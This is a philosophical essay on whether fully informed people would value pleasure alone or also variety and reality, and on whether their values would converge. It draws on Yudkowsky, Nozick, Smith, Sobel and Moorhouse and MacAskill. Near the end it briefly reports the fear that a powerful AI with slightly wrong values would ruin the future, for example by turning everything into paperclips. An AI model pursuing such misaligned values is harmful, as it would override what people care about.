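They give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of that income, and they could give away all of that income without becoming poorer. Within rich countries, richer people may even give a smaller share of their money than poorer people do.

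Moorhouse and MacAskill treat these figures as weak evidence. Some billionaires intend to give most of their money away later or when they die. People who never lose their appetite for money may also be more likely to become billionaires, in which case the figures are a poor guide to what a nurse would do with the same fortune. Billionaires also have not had their beliefs corrected. Some may think, rightly or wrongly, that charities waste whatever they receive, or that their own companies do more good than any donation could. Ana stopped paying her charity because she thought it wasted money, and went to look for a better one.

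## Whether the result would value play and variety or only pleasure

Suppose Ana has given away as much money as she wants to, and everyone she cares about is safe and well. She still has to decide how to spend her evenings. She enjoys card games and unfamiliar places, and she gets bored by the third identical evening in a row. She now knows every fact about pleasure, including how to produce it without cards, places or company. If a device could make every evening feel better than the best one she has ever had, would she still want the games?

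Being altruistic wouldn't settle this. If Ana thought that only pleasure mattered, her kindness would lead her to give everyone else a device too.

The device differs from her present life in two ways, because the feeling never changes and nothing happens outside her head. Other futures separate the two:

| Future | Is it varied? | Does she do anything real? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sits in a chair and feels the same bliss for ever | No | No |
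| A simulation gives her endless new adventures with people who don't exist | Yes | No |
| She plays the same card game with her brother for ever, and loves it every time | No | Yes |
| She keeps learning new games with her friends | Yes | Yes |

So if Ana dislikes the idea of the chair, she may be objecting to the repetition, to the unreality, or to both.

### Fun Theory

Yudkowsky wrote most of his Fun Theory essays in 2008 and 2009, partly to answer the worry that a perfect future would be dull. In *High Challenge* (2008), he imagines machines doing all the work while people play computer games. Good games are difficult, so someone writes a program to help players who get stuck. Making a game hard and then easier again seems wasteful, so the designers make it easy from the start. Eventually the player stares forever at a screen showing "YOU WIN".

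Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to treat every goal as just something to reach. A runner who could win by pressing a button would not get what she wanted from the race. Some goals, though, are mainly about the result. If a scientist has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers her one for $30, she should buy it, because the patients' suffering matters far more than her enjoyment of the search. But she can't go on curing cancer forever, so for the long run he recommends activities that are worth doing as well as finishing, with real effort and a real chance of failure.

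One reader objected that memories of a journey are part of the state a person ends up in, so we don't need to value the journey separately. On that view, a button that gave a runner false memories of a hard race would be as good as running it. Anyone who would refuse to press the button cares about something besides the final state of their own mind.

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky adds that an activity should teach people something. For example, someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn from it that a sequence of moves may swap a few pieces and leave the others in place, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. Solving a second scrambled cube can still be fun, but the person learns less from it.

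Yudkowsky contrasts this with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives inside a computer, where software changes his passions at random intervals. He has written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years, but now he loves carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because Peer learned nothing new from carving the latest leg.

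Some readers defended Peer. One imagined him finding something unexpected crawling in the wood of the 89,402nd leg and having to rethink everything he knew about table legs. That defence accepts Yudkowsky's standard, because Peer would be learning. Another reader rejected the standard and asked for some respect for the simple pleasure of doing things, educational or not. Ana might agree, because her favourite card game is one whose rules she has known since she was nine.

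Novelty might also run out. Yudkowsky writes that "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun", because nobody can have the same insight twice. He expects the supply to last, since each insight makes new problems possible to solve. He suggests an analogy with the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the longest time that any program of a given size can run before it stops. No single method can solve it for every size, so there will always be something new to discover about larger programs. But Ana might not keep enjoying new puzzles, even if they never run out. One reader could not see why solving yet another arbitrary mathematical problem would be any better than carving another table leg.

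### Which repetitions should bore us?

A taste for variety can't be a dislike of all repetition, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) proposes that people should tolerate repetition at the lowest level, such as breathing, and at the highest, such as thinking or caring about other people, but look for novelty in between. For example, playing the same stage of a video game for ever would be boring even if the colours changed slightly each time.

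Yudkowsky admits that human boredom probably doesn't work quite like this and responds to simpler things, such as how predictable or surprising something seems. He is describing how boredom ought to work in the long run. The procedure, however, begins with the boredom Ana has. She might tire of a difficult subject while she still had a great deal to learn from it, and never tire of a song she stopped learning from years ago. Yudkowsky's ideal would be part of her values only if she came to prefer it on reflection.

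One commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Many people seem happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and when they want a new car or a new partner, they may want the status rather than the novelty. Yudkowsky replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same food every day or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. Both could be right about Ana's neighbours, who may want some variety but much less than Yudkowsky does. That would fit surveys of values across nations, in which stimulation ranks low.

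In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over again. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either.

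He thinks losing even one such value could make the future worthless. At least one reader did not share the intuition about endless replay. The example may also persuade people partly because they imagine themselves getting bored by the repetitions. But the mind he describes would enjoy the last replay as much as the first, so if that future would be bad, it can't be because anyone in it is suffering.

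### Is boredom only a means?

Boredom is useful because it makes people look for something better. A simple calculation shows how far usefulness could justify it.

Suppose dinner at Ana's usual restaurant is worth 8 to her. A new restaurant has a 0.1 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.9 chance of being worth 4. The first visit is therefore worth

(0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 4) = 4.6

on average, which is 3.4 less than her usual dinner. But if the new place is better, she gains 2 on every later evening. With n evenings still to come, she should try it if

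0.1 × 2 × n > 3.4, so n > 17.

An agent that cared only about these scores would try the new restaurant if it had years of dinners ahead of it, but not in its last fortnight. If 10 were the highest possible score, it would stop exploring once it found a restaurant worth 10, and eat there every night. Yudkowsky denies that every intelligent agent would share human boredom, because an agent can explore to improve its scores and stop when exploring no longer improves them. In his view, evolution gave people boredom because exploring helped their ancestors, but people now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake.

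A commenter replied that boredom is useful to any agent with a lot left to explore, and that it is at least partly a tool in humans too. People get bored of some tasks more than others, and they mostly don't tire of food or sex. The usefulness of boredom is a good reason to expect many intelligent agents to behave for a long time as if they get bored. It is less clear that they would keep looking for novelty after they had finished exploring, and a long enough future might leave a great deal of time after that.

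Ana would probably leave her perfect restaurant eventually, but she might do so only to get more pleasure. By the fiftieth visit, she might be so tired of the dinner that her enjoyment had dropped from 10 to 5. To find out whether she also values variety for its own sake, we would have to ask whether she would still leave if her enjoyment stayed at 10 forever.

### The argument for going straight to the pleasure

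The case for a life of pure pleasure has five steps:

1. Ana's emotions reward some activities, such as playing games and exploring, with pleasure.
2. She came to value those activities because of the pleasure.
3. So pleasure is what she really values, and the activities are means to it.
4. With all the facts, she knows that the device would give her more pleasure than the activities do.
5. So she stops valuing the activities, as she stopped wanting to give to the charity that wasted her money.

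The conclusion follows if her values are only summaries of what has felt good. *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, a short forum post, defends a view like this, suggesting that people's values began as rules of thumb for improving valence, or how good or bad an experience feels. Trying to maximise pleasure directly often goes wrong, so people learned to follow rules such as "keep your friends" and "try new things", and then came to value what the rules recommended for its own sake. If the device worked, Ana would no longer need the rules.

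The author adds that if you value something other than experience for its own sake, then probably either the thing is a means to better experience or some process without feelings has at some point been able to change your values. But evolution has no feelings, and it shaped Ana's liking for pleasure as well as her liking for novelty. If that origin discredits her liking for novelty, it should also discredit her liking for pleasure. The author could reply that whenever Ana feels pleasure, she knows directly that it is good. That may be true, but it doesn't show that nothing else is good.

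### From the cause of a value to its object

The weakest step is from 2 to 3, because the reward that taught a person to want something can be different from what they want. Suppose Ana first played cards because her grandmother gave her a biscuit after every game. The biscuits caused her to love cards, but she now plays without them, and giving her a biscuit would not satisfy her love of cards.

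Pleasure is a harder case than the biscuits, because it still comes with the game. Ana would probably stop playing cards if they stopped giving her any pleasure, but pleasure could be a condition of her wanting to play without being her aim. Similarly, she would stop having dinner with a friend who insulted her every time, but she doesn't have dinner with her friends in order to avoid insults.

Play in young animals supports the same distinction. One reader of *High Challenge* pointed out that kittens build useful skills when they play. But kittens presumably don't play in order to become better hunters, and Panksepp's young rats kept playing even without a cortex. Like a mother's love, play can have an evolutionary benefit that the animal isn't aiming at. This counts against the idea that play is only a means to skill, but it doesn't show whether the animals want the play itself or the pleasure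 of it, since both would produce the same chasing and wrestling.

Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. If he takes a painkiller for a headache while writing a blog post, relieving the pain may not be his most important reason, because he may also want to finish the post. To show that people value only happiness, one would have to show that it is the only thing they want for its own sake in every decision, not just that it plays some part in most of them.

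Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he wouldn't take one. Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than science, and Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them. Each was surprised by the other's attitude. They agreed on what the pills would do, so correcting their beliefs about them would not have ended the disagreement.

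Yudkowsky also says he would refuse to enter a simulated world with simulated people, even if he could take a pill afterwards to forget that it was simulated. Forgetting would remove any later distress, so someone who wanted only to feel good should accept. This counts against a reply that a defender of pleasure could make, that Yudkowsky refused the first pill because the thought of it was unpleasant.

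One commenter thought that Yudkowsky had stopped asking why he valued discovery. If he values it and other people don't, the commenter wrote, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is the final reason. The commenter also suggested calling the final reason for any action "happiness" by convention. That would make the claim true by definition, but it wouldn't help a defender of the device, because Ana could then be pursuing happiness by refusing the device and spending the evening losing at cards.

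The objection to step 3 is therefore strong, but it shows only that the argument needs another premise. If pleasure is the only thing Ana wants for its own sake, the remaining steps work. Some people seem close to wanting only pleasure. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to become "orgasmium" (matter that does nothing but feel intense pleasure) once nobody else needed help.

For most people, the pleasure may also be hard to separate from the rest of the value. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay about how minds hold values, uses friendship as an example. Caring about a friend includes noticing them in the street, remembering what they are like, and missing them during activities that are better with them. Without these, the feeling of warmth would soon fade, or at least would no longer lead back to the friendship. Ana's love of cards may similarly include habits, memories of her grandmother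 and a wish to beat her brother at last. A device that supplied only the pleasure would leave out most of what she cares about, although she could still decide that the pleasure was worth the loss.

### The experience machine

Philosophers usually discuss this question through a thought experiment by Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Once inside, you would think everything was really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. As the Prindle Institute explains his point, people distinguish between experiencing doing something and actually doing it, and want their happiness to depend on real accomplishments.

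Ana's choice about plugging into the machine shows if she cares about reality, but not if she cares about variety. She could fill it with a thousand different adventures or with the same dinner every night, and someone happy to plug in might still insist on the adventures.

People can also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with reality. Ana might worry that the machine would break down, or that nobody would look after her patients. Correcting her beliefs would remove the first worry, and we can imagine a world in which her patients don't need her. But she might still refuse just because she prefers the life she already has.

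Philosophers have devised variants to separate a love of reality from a love of the status quo. One of them reverses the question. Suppose Ana learns that she has been in a machine all along. Her brother, the hospital and the card games are all simulated, and she can either stay or wake up to a real life that she knows nothing about. Her two answers together reveal more than either does alone:

| Would she enter the machine? | Would she leave it? | Likely explanation |
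|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | She cares about reality |
| No | No | She is attached to the life she has |
| Yes | No | She cares more about how life feels than whether it is real |
| Yes | Yes | She wants a change, or the details of the two lives matter most |

Even these explanations are uncertain. If Ana stays in the machine, she may be staying for her brother. She knows he is simulated, but she has loved him for thirty years and he may seem as real to her as ever. If she leaves, she may be hoping that her real life will be more pleasant. In a cleaner test, she would choose between the two lives for a stranger who was familiar with neither, and both lives would be equally pleasant. Ana would then have no status quo of her own to protect.

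Another problem with using the machine to find out what a fully informed person would value is that it creates false beliefs. Ana knows all the facts when she plugs in, but the machine then makes her believe that she has written a novel. If she has to keep her true beliefs, some of the pleasure may disappear. One of Yudkowsky's commenters doubted that the discovery pill could work at all, because the mind would look for its achievement and find nothing. Plain bliss avoids this difficulty, since a person can feel wonderful without believing anything false. So the chair in the first table may suit a well-informed hedonist better than the machine, though it would seem even less attractive to someone who wants variety.

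### What if Ana could edit her boredom?

A device that gives constant pleasure already changes how boredom works, because ordinary pleasures fade with repetition. *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay about ideal futures, proposes making this change deliberately. The essay acknowledges that boredom is useful now, partly because it encourages scientific progress, but argues that if progress stopped making life much better, people could remove boredom or choose when to feel it. It argues that this is less strange than it sounds, since people already manage their emotions by avoiding company that makes them miserable.

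*Against Against Boredom*, a reply by one of that essay's readers, uses a simple model to argue that the edit would improve people's feelings without improving their lives. Let V be the number of future states that an agent could still reach, so V falls to zero when the agent dies. The agent tries to increase V, and it feels

pleasure = (change in V) + c,

where c is a fixed part of its emotional make-up. Suppose Ana's V is stuck at 100. If c is −5, she feels −5 every day, which we can think of as boredom. If she changes c to 5, she feels 5 every day. Her V is still 100, so on this model she has changed her mood and nothing else.

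The reply offers this as a toy theory, which assumes that V measures how well the agent's life is going. A hedonist would say that Ana's life has improved by 10 a day. V is also a doubtful measure for people who aren't hedonists. Ana could keep more futures open by never marrying, never choosing a career and never promising anyone anything, and few people would call that the best life. The reply also makes a more modest suggestion, that people shouldn't remove boredom until they understand why they have it. This is good advice now, but it wouldn't restrain Ana, because she knows exactly why she has it.

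Whether she would edit out her boredom depends on what she dislikes about a boring evening. If she minds only the unpleasant feeling, the edit solves the whole problem and she should welcome it. If she wants her evenings to contain something new, the edit would leave that desire unsatisfied and stop her from noticing. Offering her a pill against boredom would therefore test her love of variety, just as offering her a pill against remorse would test her kindness.

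People disagree about whether pleasure alone would be enough. *Utopic Nightmares* describes asking a critic whether he would accept a way to feel the thrill of discovery directly once there was nothing left to discover. He said he would rather die, and that he would find it morally repugnant to alter his mind so that he no longer cared about learning. But *Book Review*, an essay about Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss permanent bliss by reflex. People who could do anything they liked would still have bliss to fall back on if they found nothing better to do.

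If Ana tried the edit, her approval afterwards would be no better evidence than the egoist's approval of the year at sea. She would probably be delighted, as Peer is with his table legs. A commenter on *High Challenge* said that most people wouldn't object to having a slab of jelly for a brain either, once they had it. The comparison is a little unfair, because jelly feels nothing and Ana would feel wonderful, which surely matters.

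### Choosing what kind of person to be

Yudkowsky's own reason for refusing is a preference about himself. In *High Challenge*, he writes, "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become." He doesn't think something is justified just because it's part of human nature. He distinguishes what people are from what they wish they were, and he doesn't wish to be more passive.

Ana's boredom and pleasure can't give her this reason by themselves. She finds tonight dull, and she can deal with that either by going out or by editing the boredom. To choose, she needs a view on whether she wants to remain a person who finds such evenings dull. She already knows exactly what both futures would be like, and those facts don't give her that view.

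But her view may already be among the responses she started with. If she recoils from the thought of herself smiling in a chair for a million years, that reaction is a pretheoretic intuition, and the procedure keeps it unless it fades when she understands the case better. It might fade if she is recoiling from the loneliness of the scene, or from its resemblance to a hospital ward, and then imagines everyone she loves in the chairs beside her. If it doesn't fade, she can answer the question from her emotions and the facts. A person who never had such a reaction could learn all the same facts and choose the chair.

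Ana can have the preference and still change how her boredom works. Yudkowsky once worried that if he fully understood how intelligence worked, every problem would start to look the same and nothing would interest him again. He suggested that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably choose never to get bored with its own basic ways of thinking. That edit would protect a love of learning. Similarly, Ana could turn off her boredom during night shifts, when it helps nobody, and leave it on for the rest of the week.

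She would need to arrange in advance for it to come back, since she would feel no need for it while it was off. If she wanted only pleasure, she would have no reason to do so.

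## Whether fully informed people would agree

Suppose Ana turns down the pleasure device and Ben accepts it. Both know all the facts, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning. Perhaps they don't need to resolve their disagreement, just as they wouldn't if they had ordered different meals. But the philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would agree about what is worth wanting.

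Smith's idea of full rationality requires slightly more than value reconstruction does. According to *Do the desires of rational agents converge* (Sobel 1999), a fully rational person in Smith's sense has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly. Smith took these conditions from Bernard Williams, and added that the person must not be depressed or apathetic and must care whether their desires are coherent and justified. None of these conditions specifies what the person must want. If Smith had also required wanting the right things, fully rational people would agree by definition.

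### Why reasons might have to be shared

Smith began with how people argue about reasons. If Ana says there is a reason to refuse the device and Ben denies it, they seem to contradict each other. But if "a reason" meant a reason relative to the speaker's own desires, they could both be right, just as two people in different cities can both be right when one says it is raining and the other says it isn't. Smith concluded that a claim about reasons is a claim about what all fully rational people would want in the circumstances, so nobody would have any reasons if those people's desires did not converge.

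Smith also argued that if Ana's rational desires depend on whatever desires she happened to start with, they depend on an arbitrary fact, and an arbitrary fact cannot justify anything.

Sobel rejects both arguments. Ana and Ben can be talking about the same thing as long as they are discussing the same person's reasons. Whether Ana has a reason to refuse the device depends on what she would want after deliberating properly, and Ben can be wrong about that, just as he can be wrong about what red wine does to her body. Sobel answers the argument about arbitrariness with his own preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla. He could have been perfectly rational without this preference, but it still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. Smith's view also strangely implies that someone who had deliberated perfectly, and then learned that other rational people had reached different desires,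 would have no reason to avoid pain.

These replies seem right, but they show only that reasons don't require agreement. Fully rational people might agree anyway.

### Tastes and ideals

Smith accepted that reflection would not make everyone like the same drinks. He preferred beer to wine, but thought he could still agree with a wine drinker about what each of them had reason to do. If he came to prefer wine, he said, he would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine. He treated a preference as part of a person's circumstances, so two people with different tastes can agree on what to want in each set of circumstances.

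This works only for preferences that people are content to follow whatever they happen to be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, whom Sobel quotes, disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. But he wanted not to be cruel, even if he came to want to be. Gibbard called the first kind of preference a taste and the second an ideal.

Ben treats his love of real achievement as a taste. If he would enjoy the chair more, he sees no reason to stay out of it. Ana treats hers as an ideal. She knows she would be delighted once she was in the chair, but she doesn't want to become someone who is happy there. So they disagree about what Ana should do if she would love the chair, and Smith's treatment of beer and wine doesn't resolve that disagreement.

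Sobel concludes that everyone's desires would converge only if people agreed on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then had the same ideals. This requires more than agreement about morality. Someone might want to keep dressing fashionably even if they stopped caring about fashion, without thinking that badly dressed people are immoral or irrational. Gibbard called an ideal like this "existential" because it is a choice about what kind of person to be. For desires to converge, full rationality would have to remove all such ideals or make everyone share them.

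Even then, Ana and Ben might compete, because Smith meant that people's desires would have the same form. If everyone ended up wanting only their own pleasure, that would count as convergence. So even if Smith is right, Ana would still want the last hospital bed for her brother while Ben wanted it for his daughter. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines a related tension in Smith's book, between the claim that ideal desires converge and the special reasons parents have to care for their own children.

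### What past agreement can tell us

Smith supported his prediction with history. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people were discovering the same truths, ones that aren't obvious. He pointed out that some disputes that once seemed impossible to settle have ended, and that people who share a rich moral vocabulary must already agree about a lot.

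Derek Parfit expressed a more cautious hope than Smith's in *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that past failures to agree about ethics should not discourage us, because he thought belief in gods had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. Open disbelief by a majority is very recent, so non-religious ethics is at an early stage, and we can't yet predict whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics.

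Smith said he substantially agreed with Parfit, but Sobel points out that this undermines Smith's own historical argument. If religious authority settled many past disputes, their outcomes are poor evidence of what informed people would conclude without it. Many arguments also succeeded because of factual mistakes, an audience in no position to object, or a charming speaker. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. He would also need to show that this agreement would extend to every possible rational being. Otherwise, as Sobel says, we could make ourselves right by killing the people who disagreed. *Converging on values* (1999), another reply to Smith, is also pessimistic about convergence.

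*Convergence and Compromise* gives an example of agreement that came from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy in the 19th century, and the US government pushed hard to end the practice. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, and if so, it would count as moral agreement in a survey of sincere opinions, even though it began with government pressure.

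In their essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the worldwide trend towards liberal values. They offer several explanations besides growing wisdom. Such values may suit industrial economies, or they may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise early and win wars. Trade also gives countries a reason to conform. None of these explanations implies that the trend would continue among people who did nothing but reflect. We are also poor judges of whether the trend is progress, because we grew up with the values it produced.

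This weakens the evidence for convergence but provides little evidence against it. Threats and bad arguments can also keep people disagreeing. For example, two neighbouring peoples may disagree about which foods are unclean because their priests wanted them to, and the disagreement might disappear if both learned why they had been taught their food rules.

### Smith's change of mind

Thirty years after his book, Smith (2024) concedes in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that his argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, someone who thinks morality consists of rules nobody could reasonably reject. Has either of them made a mistake?

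Smith can't say that fully informed people would agree without knowing which premises deserve belief, and he can't work that out without assuming which conclusion ideal reasoners would reach. In 1994 he tried to blame disagreement on groupthink and intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not identify either without making the same assumption.

He also explains why agreement among actual people would not have been enough. Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree, but people with different desires would have agreed on something else. Smith wanted morality not to depend on such accidents, so he needed every possible rational being to converge. The prediction about Ana and Ben is much weaker, since it would come true if human beings just happened to be alike.

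Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. Agents have desires and act on their beliefs about how to satisfy them, and a better agent does this more reliably. Suppose Ana is saving for a trip. Her future self might spend the money on something else, or Ben might steal it. She would be more likely to succeed if she and everyone around her wanted all agents to have the abilities they need to pursue their goals, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Smith therefore counts these two desires as part of being an ideal agent. Ideal agents can otherwise live in very different ways, and he thinks he was wrong to want agreement about that. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) develops the view into two moral principles that people must weigh against each other.

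If this argument works, Hume's knave is a defective agent. But he could accept that description and keep the wallet. He has true beliefs and consistent desires, but lacks two desires that Smith added to the definition of an ideal agent. Sobel warned in 1999 that anyone could guarantee convergence by counting people as having deliberated properly only once they reached approved conclusions. Smith's new account is closer to this than his old one was, though he gives an independent reason for the desires he adds. He also accepts that these desires are vague, and thinks people may have to agree on social rules to make them precise. So Ana and Ben could both be ideal in his sense and still disagree about how much help they owe to strangers.

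### Caligula and the man who ignored Tuesdays

Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer. He has no false beliefs and his desires don't conflict. Telling him that his victims are in agony won't change his mind, because he wants them to be in agony.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper subtitled "Ideally Coherent Eccentrics and the Contingency of What Matters".

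*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, discusses a version of the case in which the man's indifference to pain covers only future Tuesdays. At midnight on Monday his preferences change, and he bitterly regrets scheduling a painful operation for Tuesday. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves would effectively be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self go through with it. He seems less like one person with an odd preference than like several people in conflict. Being both eccentric and coherent may be harder than it looks, though Caligula seems to be both.

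Street is a constructivist. Walden (2018) explains in *Practical Reason Not as Such* that constructivists think something is valuable when its value follows from the point of view of a creature that already values things. Kantian constructivists believe some moral conclusions follow from every such point of view, so Caligula must be mistaken. Humean constructivists, including Street, think what follows depends on what the creature values, so he may not be mistaken.

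Many people find it hard to accept that Caligula has good reason to torture anyone. In a comment on the blog exapologist (2013), a reader attracted to Street's view called eccentrics like Caligula a potential difficulty for it, and noted that part of Street's reply was to set aside certain linguistic intuitions. Ana can predict that Caligula would keep torturing people after learning every fact, whether or not she calls his motive a reason. That prediction is enough to show that information and coherence don't guarantee kindness.

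David Lewis took a position between Smith's and Street's. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) proposes that values are exactly what we would tend to value in ideal circumstances. This makes facts about value depend on facts about our psychology, so whether people would agree is an empirical question. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

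The theory also has to say who "we" are. If "we" includes Caligula, very little may count as a value. If "we" are only the people who respond as the speaker does, agreement is easy to reach but doesn't show that anyone else would agree. Egan (2012) says in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* that a recurring problem for theories of this type is that people might not converge.

### From possible people to real ones

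Caligula is a good counterexample to the claim that every informed and coherent being would want the same things, because that claim covers all possible beings and a single exception refutes it. But he is not evidence against the claim that nearly all humans would want roughly the same things. Similarly, we can imagine a perfectly coherent man who wants to eat only gravel, but this gives us no reason to expect people to disagree about what to eat.

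Showing that real people would agree requires evidence that their feelings are similar enough to begin with and that reflection keeps them similar. Evidence that either condition fails would show that they would disagree. Field studies and computer models each address part of this question, but no study has combined real human feelings with complete information.

Psychopaths are the closest thing to a real Caligula, although most are probably indifferent to other people's suffering rather than eager for it. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a collection of readers' comments on a later essay, quotes Yudkowsky as suggesting that a psychopath shares a moral outlook with everyone else if, fully informed, they would take a pill that made them stop being one. He would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care about others was damaged. He accepts that some psychopaths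 might refuse.

Yudkowsky's own answer is weak evidence of how psychopaths would answer, because he already cares about other people and so wants to go on caring. A psychopath might take the pill to make life less lonely, or might see it as Ana would see a pill that made her care deeply about gravel. Asking real psychopaths would help a little, but their answers might change once they knew what it was like to feel pity.

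### Ten metres or a hundred miles

Smith's critics showed that convergence is not guaranteed. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that we should not even expect it. They ask whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would form an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

They think much of today's agreement is about instrumental goods. For example, one person may think a good life is a pleasant one, and another may think it is one that satisfies a person's preferences. They can work together for years on curing diseases, because ill people tend to feel bad and can't do what they want. But with much greater power, the first might turn life into an unchanging state of bliss in which people have fewer and fewer preferences, and the second would think life was getting worse. Similarly, Ana and Ben would both vote for a better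 hospital, but they might discover how much they disagree only after everyone was well.

The second part of the argument is that people have done very little moral reflection. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will be close together whichever way they go, but they may not be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by only one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Similarly, if Ana cares very slightly more than Ben about consistency, they might still agree on nearly everything after a year of reflection. After a million years, she might have given up her special love for her brother, while Ben might have kept his for his daughter.

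The best reply is that reflection may bring people's values closer together, even if they start out thinking in different directions. In mathematics, people who think for longer usually agree more, because mistakes tend to come to light. Reflection about values might work similarly if a few strong human feelings, such as horror at torture, led everyone to reject conclusions that conflicted too much with them.

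Moorhouse and MacAskill describe moral reflection as at least partly a random walk. Neither they nor their opponents have shown whether human feelings pull people towards the same values. People often move towards the views of those who have thought longer about a question, but this could be because their feelings pull them the same way or because they want to sound clever.

Part of the argument applies less to Ana than to real people in the distant future. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced technology to let people change their own natures, with some remaining basically human and others becoming computer programs that rewrite themselves. Their values could then diverge in many more ways. The procedure leaves less room for this because it lets a person's feelings change only as far as the truth and reflection would change them.

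### The choices inside the procedure

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, the correct view may strike most people as strange. People who learned it might agree with one another about it but have no motivation to act on it. Or, if believing a moral truth always motivates people, they might prefer not to learn it.

But if subjectivism is true, what is good depends on people's attitudes. Then what Ana should want is much closer to what she already wants, though she has less reason to expect Ben to share it. A subjectivist could say that the good is what people would want after some ideal process of reflection. That would make Ana and Ben agree only if the process led them to the same conclusions.

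If one process of reflection were objectively correct, everybody would have to use it. But subjectivists usually doubt that any values are objectively correct, and it is unclear why they should accept an objectively correct way of choosing them. If each person instead reflects in the way they currently prefer, they will face choices that the facts don't settle, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters. Ana has to decide how to deal with inconsistent preferences, and whether to insist on consistency at all. She also has to decide how much a simple theory should count against her first intuitions, a choice that changed the results in computer models of reflective equilibrium. Finally, she has to decide which arguments to find persuasive and how far from her present views she is willing to go.

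That last choice may matter a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine you are buying your partner a birthday present. You suspect that after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. Would you then decide not to buy the present? Ana might take this conclusion as a sign that her reflection had gone wrong and stop reflecting, while someone else might take it as a discovery.

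The values themselves also contain free parameters. Suppose Ana and Ben both become utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer can feel it, and which of countless experiences, most of which no human has ever had, is the best. If they had 20 questions like this to answer, and a 90% chance of agreeing on each one, the chance that they would agree on all of them would be

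0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12,

or about 12%.

This calculation treats the questions as independent, but they may not be. If Ana and Ben agreed about the first ten because they had similar feelings, those feelings would probably help them agree about the rest. In the extreme case, a single feeling would settle all 20 questions, and the chance of complete agreement would still be 90%.

A subjectivist can also reply that people don't need an objective standard to agree. Nearly everyone likes sweet food, because human tongues are similar and our ancestors needed sugar. Nearly everyone might likewise end up wanting children to be safe. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce the agreement needed, which they compare to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They are probably right about choosing the best of a billion unfamiliar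 kinds of bliss, since nothing in our past prepared us to compare them. But Ana and Ben don't need that kind of luck to agree that children should not starve.

### How exact does the agreement have to be?

Yudkowsky fears that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would make the future worthless, for example by turning everything into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument doesn't apply to other people with enormous power. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in an experience machine. If they still thought so after reflection, a future they designed would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith calls the claim that most humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

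He borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share the same stations through the middle of a city and then separate. It hardly matters which line people take between the shared stations. A utilitarian and a religious believer both think we should give to charity, but with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

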